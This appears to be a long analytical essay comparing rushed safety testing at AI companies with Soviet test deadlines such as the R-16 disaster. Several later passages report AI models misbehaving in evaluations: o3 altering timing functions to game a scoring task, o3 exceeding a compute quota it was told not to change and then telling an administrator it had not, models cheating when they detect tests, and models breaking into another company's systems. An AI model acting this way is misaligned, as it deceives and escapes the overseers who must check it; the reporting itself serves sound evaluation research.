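# Shortened safety testing at AI labs compared with Soviet test deadlines

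## Safety testing before an AI release and deadlines in the Soviet Union

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before they release it. From 2023 to 2025, employees, outside testers and plaintiffs in lawsuits reported that some of these companies had scheduled launches around a rival's and shortened testing to meet the date. Soviet engineers also had deadlines that left too little time for tests, but those deadlines came from the state plan or the political calendar. Comparing the two cases helps to separate the effect of competition on safety testing from the effect of any fixed deadline.

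In May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its GPT-4o model on a date its leaders had set. Its testers did the checks for catastrophic risks in one week, despite employees' complaints, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners.

In the autumn of 1960, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, and the designer Mikhail Yangel hoped to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a successful first flight of the R-16 intercontinental missile as a present for 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, their crew was still working around the fuelled missile on 24 October, running several tests at once because time was short, when the rocket exploded and killed about 90 people.

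### What the testing consists of

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before its release. The cheapest tests are automated. A program gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, for example on pathogens or breaking into computers, and scores the answers. Experts also try by hand to get the model to do harm, which the industry calls red-teaming. OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 people from outside the company had helped to assess GPT-4o in this way. Some companies then give outside organisations access to the model to run their own tests. METR and Apollo Research, two research groups, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, do much of this work.

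The last step is a review of the results. At OpenAI in 2024, a Safety Advisory Group read the reports and made a recommendation, the company's leadership made the decision, and the board of directors oversaw it. The company publishes the tests and their results in a system card.

An AI company's safety framework is its own set of written rules on which test results require safeguards or a delayed launch. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as it stood in May 2024, the company would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score back down. Such a rule can delay a launch only if the test results are ready beforehand.

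Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued in February 2023 that no company can perfect a product in a laboratory and that "you have to get it out and test it with people." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark as a cause for concern. Mehdi's argument is reasonable for ordinary faults, because a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can call back a missile after launch. The argument is much weaker when a model could help with biological weapons, because a few early users could do the damage before anyone noticed.

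### Why the last step loses the time

Testers need the finished model, or something close to it, and training keeps changing a model until late in the schedule. A company can start some of the work earlier. OpenAI studied earlier checkpoints of GPT-4o, versions saved partway through its development, and used the weaknesses it found to design tests for later ones. But a result for an old version may not hold for the new one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change so much in the last 20 business days before release that outside testers end up with the wrong version. The testing window therefore runs from the arrival of a near-final model to the release date.

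In a hypothetical schedule, a company allows 26 weeks to build a model and four to test it, but building takes three weeks longer than planned, an overrun of about 12 percent. The testers keep their four weeks if the company delays the launch by three weeks. If the launch date stays fixed, they have one week, a 75 percent cut. This can happen without anyone deciding that safety matters less, because testing is the only step left to shorten.

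Safety testing is also the one step that a launch can physically do without, since a half-tested rocket can still fly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how organisations across high-tech work make up for delays by cutting into safety margins. In one of its examples, which involves neither a market nor a plan target, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* to get it back to sea sooner, and later lost the vessel.

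Managers who will not move the release date can launch with fewer features, as OpenAI did when it held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features, or compress the tests into less time. Automated question sets can be finished sooner by using more computers. Human work is hard to compress because an expert needs days to learn how a model tends to behave and can investigate a strange result only after it appears.

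The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models, had one week. The researchers argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

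If a dangerous behaviour has a 5 percent chance of appearing on any one day of testing, independently of the other days, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, in five days and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, in twenty. Real testing is less even, because the easy faults turn up first. The first week therefore finds more than a later one, and a company can honestly believe that a week was enough. A short testing period mostly leaves out the search for faults that nobody had a ready-made test for.

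### Two kinds of Soviet date

A Soviet plan deadline was the date by which an enterprise or ministry had to report its target as met. According to *Soviet Defense Industry*, an overview on the GlobalSecurity website, a weapons design bureau normally had two years to produce a prototype and submit it for state testing. If it missed the plan even by a small margin, managers and workers lost their bonuses, which could equal half of the staff's annual pay. In factories, the same arrangement led to storming (*shturmovshchina*), a rush to meet the target at the end of a planning period.

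A Soviet design bureau's deadline fell at the start of official testing, whereas an AI company's launch date falls at the end. A bureau running late therefore had a reason to hand over a prototype that wasn't ready and leave the state's testers to find the faults, so it shortened its own checks first.

Planned dates could also be unrealistic from the start. A secret decree of February 1967 scheduled the first launch of the N1, the rocket meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon, for the third quarter of that year. According to RussianSpaceWeb, nobody thought this date achievable even on the day the decree was signed, and the rocket had still not flown at the start of 1969.

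An anniversary date was a political holiday by which leaders or managers wanted a success to report, and the most important was 7 November. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* relates the account of Boris Chertok, a rocket designer who wrote a history of the Soviet programme. According to Chertok, the R-16 was ahead of schedule, with a first launch due in July 1961, when Nedelin decided to fly it before the holiday, about eight months early. Chertok worked for Yangel's rival Sergei Korolev, so his claims about motives call for some caution. If his dates are right, the schedule did not require a launch by the holiday, and the R-16 could have missed it and still flown months ahead of plan.

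Soviet orders came down a long chain of command with deadlines attached. The Party leadership and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, set large programmes by decree. Below them, according to RAND, an American research institute, nine ministries produced weapons, the Ministry of Defence acquired them, and a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the two sides. Design bureaus and factories answered to the production ministries. According to NASA's history of the Soviet space programme, Leonid Smirnov, the Commission's chairman, gave one ministry and its design bureaus a week to prepare a production schedule for a rocket and a month to submit a programme of test flights.

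Two checks operated alongside this chain. Defence ministry inspectors, known as military representatives, worked inside the factories and could reject products. For each test programme, the government also formed a State Commission, a temporary body of officials, designers and officers that ran the tests and approved each launch. Khrushchev personally signed the list of members for the R-16 commission, which Nedelin chaired. His deputies included Yangel, who had designed the missile, and the commander of the test range, who was Nedelin's subordinate. The customer and the designer, who both hoped for a flight by the holiday, therefore led the body that had to judge whether the missile was ready.

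### Five questions for the evidence

The evidence on AI companies ranges from anonymous interviews to sworn testimony, and the Soviet evidence ranges from decrees to memoirs written decades later. Five questions apply to all of this evidence.

1. Who sets the date? A date that a company's own leaders choose differs from one that a competitor's launch forces on them, and both differ from a date in a government decree.
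2. Can the date move? Some dates carry a penalty and others only disappointment. The test is what happened to people who missed one.
3. Who can refuse? Formal power and its use can come apart. OpenAI's advisory group could only recommend. The R-16's State Commission could have stopped the launch, and Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's account has it accepting a repair to the fuelled missile despite the greater risk.
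4. Who bears the blame? A manager who will answer for a failed launch has a reason to wait, and one who will answer only for a late launch has a reason to go.
5. Who learns of a failure? Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the Soviet press did not print the true story until 1989. Other engineers can hardly learn from an accident that officially never happened.

### Earlier comparisons

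Little published work compares AI companies with Soviet deadlines. Kroll and colleagues come closest. In discussing permanent rush cultures, they describe how the Soviet leadership demanded faster construction of nuclear power stations, and how the constant haste led the industry to ignore design flaws before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. One row of a table in their article pairs Chernobyl with the "AI race" and its rapid product cycles, but they do not examine how long anyone had to test an AI model.

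One of their Soviet details also looks wrong. They write that a safety test at Chernobyl was delayed into the night because nearby factories needed power to meet end-of-quarter quotas, but the reactor exploded on 26 April, more than two months before the quarter ended. Even with the date corrected, the example would show that production needs delayed a test until a less prepared shift had to run it, which is a different fault from shortening a test.

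Ioannis Sidiropoulos, a legal consultant writing in To Vima forty years after the accident, likewise compares Soviet production targets and political expectations with competitive pressure in AI. He writes about governing infrastructure, mainly energy supply, and offers no evidence on testing. A 2026 forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, discusses testing under schedule pressure. It claims briefly, and without a source, that the Soviets "did not build independent verification structures" and so never reached the Moon. Military representatives and State Commissions were such structures, at least formally, and it is harder to explain why they did not stop launches like the R-16's.

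Other authors address one half of the comparison. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, uses the Soviet Union to argue that concentrated control stifles innovation, but does not address safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that companies race to be first to market at the expense of safety, and draws its parallel from commercial aviation. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, give the fullest account of schedule pressure at AI companies. They argue that this pressure shifts the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to delay a launch must show that it is unsafe. Their three historical cases are all American: the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX.

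Barkett and colleagues chose those cases because they were well documented, and they caution that such cases can show how pressure works but not how often it ends in failure. The same limit applies to the R-16, which historians know in such detail because it exploded. No detailed comparison of AI testing windows with Soviet test deadlines seems to have been published, so this one combines journalism, company documents and court filings on AI with memoirs, released archives and economic history on the Soviet Union.

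## What insiders told reporters about AI launches

The earliest evidence on hurried AI launches comes from employees who talked to reporters, most of them anonymously. The OpenAI employees who spoke to the Washington Post about GPT-4o feared retaliation, and others who spoke to Fortune feared breaking confidentiality clauses in their contracts.

An employee on a testing team knows when the team received the model, when it launched and whether colleagues asked for more time, but not what another month of tests would have found. Reporters also hear mostly from people with complaints, since employees have little reason to contact them about a launch that left plenty of time for testing. Press reports can therefore show that particular companies cut particular tests short, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

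### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. In January 2023 six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymous, told the Washington Post about pressure to move faster, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried. One said that Meta staff had circulated memos urging quicker approval of AI products. The article also cites an earlier New York Times report about a proposed "green lane" at Google that would shorten the review of potential harms.

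Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in early February, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. Emma Roth of The Verge relayed a CNBC report that Google employees had called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on internal message boards, after users spotted a factual error in the company's demonstration.

Two longer investigations followed in April. The New York Times drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, the full text of its article in Communications Today, describes how two Google reviewers assessed Bard in March and recommended that the company block its release. Two people familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, who directed the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had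 corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the list. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to launch it. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Bloomberg's report, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. Staff had informally tested Bard shortly before its launch. One employee found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving could get someone killed. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal request not to launch Bard. Gennai told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' analysis and passed it to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental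 release. Others at Google said that the company had checked Bard sufficiently and that the chatbot was safer than its competitors.

Gennai's two replies are more useful than the accusations because they describe the procedure from the accused person's side. By her account, reviewers could list risks but could not stop the launch, and the executives who could stop it included those responsible for the product. Even if she had left in the recommendation to block Bard, it would have been only advice.

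Neither investigation gives the number of days that anyone had to test Bard. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google changed the standard that a product had to meet. The company scored products in several categories before release, and child safety still required 100 percent. But Gennai told her group in December 2022 that 80 or 85 percent might be enough to launch in the category of fairness, the company's term for reducing bias. Like a shorter test, a lower pass mark helps a product launch by a given date, but it doesn't change the length of the testing window.

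Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has since confirmed part of this on the record. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which he said that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out, and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later. Bard reached the public less than four months after ChatGPT. Google's reviewers and managers disagreed about whether that was long enough to fix the issues.

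Ten months before Google released Bard, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees told the New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own guidelines on responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's responsible AI work, replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on the Bing chatbot and that six years of preparation let the company move quickly and carefully. Microsoft and Google both said they had limited the first release and built filters against harmful content.

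The reporters also saw an email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later, since the first company to release a product wins in the long run and the lead is sometimes only weeks. Schillace assumed, as Mehdi did in his remark about testing with the public, that faults could wait to be fixed. Because the email was written at the time, it is better evidence of an executive's thinking than anyone's recollection. But Schillace sent it in March, a month after the Bing launch, so it doesn't show why Microsoft launched Bing when it did.

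### GPT-4o's test week

In July 2024 the Washington Post published the first detailed account of a shortened safety test at OpenAI. Three anonymous sources familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the May launch date that company leaders had set for GPT-4o. The launch was the first major occasion to apply OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

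According to the article, as it ran in the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a party for the new model before the tests had begun. One of the three sources objected that the company had planned the celebration without knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The invitation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies book parties early and the employees themselves expected GPT-4o to pass. But it does suggest that few people at OpenAI thought a test result would change the launch date.

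Much of the detail comes from OpenAI's own side. A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, explained how the team had got ready for a week that it knew would be tight:

- In April he raised the problem with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed on a fallback plan: if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
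- A few weeks before the launch, the team began trial runs so that it could start the moment the model arrived. It lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

The representative said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. He said the team told itself afterwards not to do it again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. The company and its critics disagree on whether a week was enough, but they agree that the tests took a week, which makes that figure about as reliable as anonymous reporting can be.

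The trial runs solved part of the problem by moving the setup work to before the model arrived, so the team could spend the whole week on testing. They would not help a tester who found something strange on the fifth day and needed two more weeks to understand it. The fallback plan was also sensible, because it let OpenAI keep the launch date and change the product. But it protected the public only against faults that the team could find within the week and that the advisers, whose own time had been cut, could recognise as serious.

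Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. William Saunders, a research engineer, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Saunders had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, and Leike was describing the company in general. Their statements support the idea of a habit at OpenAI but are not evidence about the week of those tests.

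Fortune published a second account that October, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model ...* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). It relied on interviews with anonymous sources, including current and former employees and others familiar with the company. One source said the teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. The difference between nine days and a week may only reflect what each source counted, since the Washington Post described the tests for catastrophic risk and Fortune described the safety assessments as a whole.

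Fortune's sources said that safety staff had begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said that the date could not change. According to the sources, OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o for 13 May to draw attention away from Google, which was due to present new AI features at its annual I/O conference on 14 May. Plaintiffs have made the same claim in court. OpenAI denied it and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

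If the sources are right, OpenAI could usually move its launch dates, but this one had become fixed because it depended on someone else's schedule. The same launch would have been worth less to the company a day later. That makes the conference more like a Soviet anniversary than a plan deadline, although a competitor had picked the day.

Of these reports, the same article comes closest to describing a fault that a longer test might have caught. OpenAI had not fully finished or verified its safety testing when GPT-4o launched, according to one source, although the preliminary assessment was that the model was safe. A safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's views or get them to do something. The published rating was "medium", and a "high" rating would have delayed the release.

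OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests' method, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. The first point could well be true, but outsiders can't check it from what the two sides told Fortune. Even if it is true, OpenAI was still working out how to measure persuasion in GPT-4o after releasing it. The second point is weak because people misled by a chatbot rarely realize it, so they don't report it.

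Kahn and colleagues heard a similar story about o1, a model built to reason through problems step by step, which OpenAI released in September 2024. One source said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed to launch it almost as soon as training ended, mainly to impress investors during a funding round. No rival's event set the date. Many teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, but their superiors overruled them. The team that refines a model's answers for helpfulness and safety was still working on o1 weeks after the launch, though OpenAI normally finishes that step before release. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said in a statement that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely, but they did not address the timing.

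### Days for o3, six months for GPT-4

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article, which is based on accounts from eight people familiar with the company's testing. OpenAI hoped to release o3, the successor to o1, as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week with it, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and one person testing o3 called the hurry "reckless".

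Other outlets quickly repeated the story. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (The Decoder) and *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) add no firsthand sources of their own, so they and the original article count as one piece of evidence. METR tested o3 before its release and published a note under its own name.

The comparison with GPT-4 makes the drop look more sudden than it was. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o in about a week in May 2024, eleven months before Criddle's article. GPT-4's six months is the longest testing period reported for an OpenAI model, and its testers had to invent many of their tests. Later teams could reuse that work, so some shortening was reasonable, but it is hard to see how reuse alone could cut testing from six months to less than a week.

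One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. This is the most direct evidence in these reports that a week can be too short, though it comes from a single anonymous source and the article does not say what the capabilities were. o3's testers would not necessarily have needed two months to find the same things, because once a dangerous capability is known, a tester can check the next model for it in an afternoon. The two months measure how long it takes to find a danger that nobody has thought of yet, and a model that reasons better than its predecessors is likely to have one.

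The first of two further complaints from Criddle's sources was that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints of a model and then released a different version. A former member of the technical staff called this bad practice. The company said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, which covers a smaller model from earlier in 2025, lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested and says that exact scores for the model in use may vary. This confirms the practice but doesn't show how much the versions differed. Rerunning an automated test on the final version takes little effort, so the complaint matters most for slow tests by human experts, which a company is unlikely to repeat.

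The other complaint was that OpenAI had largely left one test undone. The company had promised to build customised versions of its models to find out how dangerous they could become if misused. Engineers customise a model by training it further on specialised material, for example on virology, a technique known as fine-tuning. They then measure whether the customised model could help someone make a virus more transmissible. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, on an older and less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after such training. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said on the record that it might be underestimating the worst risks of its models. The Decoder notes that the safety report on o3-mini gives a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o.

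OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, in part by automating tests. It said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks, and that there was no agreed recipe for methods such as fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

This reply is convincing for part of the work. In the system card for o3, OpenAI describes automated tests of whether the model refuses requests for harmful content, which software can run far faster than a panel of people. The company's recent models do very well on the standard set of requests, so it wrote a second, harder set. Someone has to think up those harder requests, and automation doesn't speed that up as it does the marking.

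OpenAI's reply about automation does not address everything the eight sources described. Outside groups such as METR also had only days with the model, and faster software inside OpenAI does not give them more time. Automation also can't explain the missing fine-tuning results, because the company did not run those tests. The danger that took two months to find in GPT-4 was, by definition, one that no automated test covered at the time. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing which tests it ran on GPT-4 and o3 and how many hours of expert work each model received. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much time OpenAI saved through better tools and how much by testing less.

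### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

By late 2025 Google and OpenAI had switched positions. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November to strong reviews. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. People familiar with the memo confirmed it to Bloomberg (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). According to Goldman, Altman also promised in the memo that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, would come out the following week. A person briefed on the company's thinking told Fortune (2025) that Altman treats a new competitor like a pandemic, something to fight before it spreads.

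The Verge then reported, citing sources familiar with OpenAI's plans, that the company had brought forward the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* summarises that report. Some employees reportedly asked to delay the release so they could improve the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

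Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that OpenAI had timed GPT-5.2's release in response to Google. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), she says that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had worked on the model for many months and that selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reports that executives made the same point to reporters.

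The Verge's sources said only that OpenAI had brought the launch forward by a week or two, which a company can do with a model it has been developing all year. Most of Simo's denial addresses a different claim, that OpenAI had built the model in ten days. On whether the launch was moved up, Simo and the anonymous sources contradict each other. The memo's timetable fits the sources' account better, since Altman announced the emergency and the new model together, but he could have been announcing a date that had already been set.

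The several weeks that customers spent with GPT-5.2 count in OpenAI's favour, because they suggest that a nearly finished model existed before the code red. But businesses such as Notion and Shopify were testing how well it did their work, not whether it would give dangerous help with pathogens. Employees' reported objections were also about quality. None of the sources said how long the safety tests took, so GPT-5.2 is good evidence of who sets a launch date, but not of how long safety testing lasts.

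After the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models in detail, found no major safety concerns in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that Altman later admitted a fault in the model's prose and explained that the company had put coding and reasoning first. A good outcome is weak evidence that the testers had enough time, because a hurried launch can also turn out well.

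### Outside testers in 2026

Two OpenAI releases in 2026 show that rivals do not set every launch date, and that a launch can wait when someone with enough authority wants it to. Altman told his staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, and that officials would approve access customer by customer, according to two people who spoke to The Information. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, after OpenAI had paused some training because of a security incident, as Fortune (2026) reported.

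In July 2026, some outside testers nevertheless said that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* does not give the number of these testers or name the companies that had cut their time, and it includes no company's reply on the point. It is weaker evidence about any one launch than the Financial Times report, but it adds a complaint from people outside the companies, made a year after the o3 story and about the industry in general.

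The testers also said that a company often gives researchers a single connection to the model, which they share with other testers and which cuts them off once they reach a usage limit. If five groups share a connection for five days and each needs its full capacity, each gets the equivalent of one day of testing. Larger tests also need more computing power, which costs more than some groups can afford. Two organisations with the same number of days may therefore do very different amounts of testing.

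Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies choose whether to let them test unreleased models. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who publicly protests a five-day window risks losing access to the next model. Chan was free to say this partly because he had left METR. Current testers have a reason to keep quiet, so the public complaints may understate the problem.

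Chan also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and cheat on the tests. Extra days of testing help less if a model behaves well only while it is watched, but finding out whether it does also takes time.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that the release date is becoming the wrong deadline. He wrote that a capable model with bad aims could do harm before launch, during training or the company's own tests. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during safety testing. Some evaluators want outside testing to start during training for this reason. Starting then would also move much of the work out of the last weeks before a launch, when a fixed date does the most damage.

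## What AI companies and outside testers put on record

AI companies and outside testers have also published descriptions of their testing under their own names. Anyone can compare these statements with later ones, and an organisation loses credibility if its statement turns out to be false. But companies are describing their own products, and outside testers usually work under confidentiality agreements with the company whose model they test. An admission that testing was short or incomplete is therefore better evidence than an assurance that it was sufficient.

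### How much time and access outside testers had

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, days after the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3. METR published its evaluation of both models the same day, calling it preliminary and noting that it had done the tests in a relatively short time. OpenAI wrote in the models' system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days".

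That is more than twice as long as the newspaper's sources described, so not every tester was as rushed as they were. It is still less than the 20 business days in the European code of practice, whether OpenAI counted calendar or working days. METR had even less time with GPT-4.5, which it received a week before the model's release in February 2025.

METR also had limited access. It tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI shared only some of its own test results. METR still found that o3 cheated in about 1 percent of its attempts. One task was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the functions that measured running time.

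A short test can catch behaviour this common. If a model cheats in 1 percent of attempts, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. But two more weeks with the same access would not have settled whether o3 was sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding what it can do. METR saw no sign of this in o3's output, but according to OpenAI's summary, the output would not necessarily reveal it, and a reliable check would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

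Apollo Research tested the same models for deception. In one test, o3 raised a computing quota from 100 credits to 500 after being told not to change it, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. The UK AI Security Institute tested the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and also tested an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI did not say how many days either organisation had for testing.

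METR's findings also reached the public too late to affect a launch. The list of evaluations that appears alongside METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 to launch day, and the report on GPT-4o to August 2024, twelve weeks after launch. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but the public could not have used them to argue for a delay.

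METR was still short of time in 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It ran a minimal set of 38 difficult software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do (METR 2026). The tasks were not hard enough to establish that limit, and METR would have had to develop more. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. METR did not say how many days it had.

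Later that month METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR rates a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

- If cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours.
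- If it counted as success, the figure was more than 270 hours.
- If METR left those attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error running from 13 hours to 11,400.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its competitors on test scores OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI. Extra days would have helped only if METR had used them to write tasks that were harder to cheat on.

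OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it understood the review as a check for confidential material and had not changed any conclusions because of it. But it also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that readers should not mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". That warning applies to every evaluation done on similar terms, even if the evaluators did not mention it.

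Like Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, METR has doubts about testing just before a launch. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves could steal a powerful model before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) confirms that outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, too late to catch the faults behind the Hugging Face incident.

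For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risks over a fixed period from 16 February to 16 March. The schedule did not depend on launches, so no company could shorten the assessment by bringing a product forward. However, the companies kept the right to approve any disclosure of non-public information.

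### Releases without a safety report

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who complained that companies used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models.

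Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available. Google had also called Bard an experiment in 2023. In both cases, the company applied a lower standard to a product that people were already using.

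Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, in August. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

Without the document, outsiders cannot tell whether a company did not test its model or tested it and did not publish the results. All three companies may have run every test they considered necessary and delayed writing up the results, which takes staff time and is easy to postpone when a launch is near. The companies also decided for themselves whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model and whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experiment.

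### Rules that depend on a rival's conduct

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released o3. The new version dropped the "Medium" limit. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI could now release a "High" risk model once it had taken suitable steps to reduce the danger.

The company also dropped its requirement to test models before release for their power to persuade people, the category in which a researcher had questioned GPT-4o's rating. According to Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, it also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which the Financial Times had just reported it was neglecting. One safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment and that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it. But OpenAI published the rules for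 judging o3 after most of the model's testing was over.

The most disputed change was a clause about competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the framework, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

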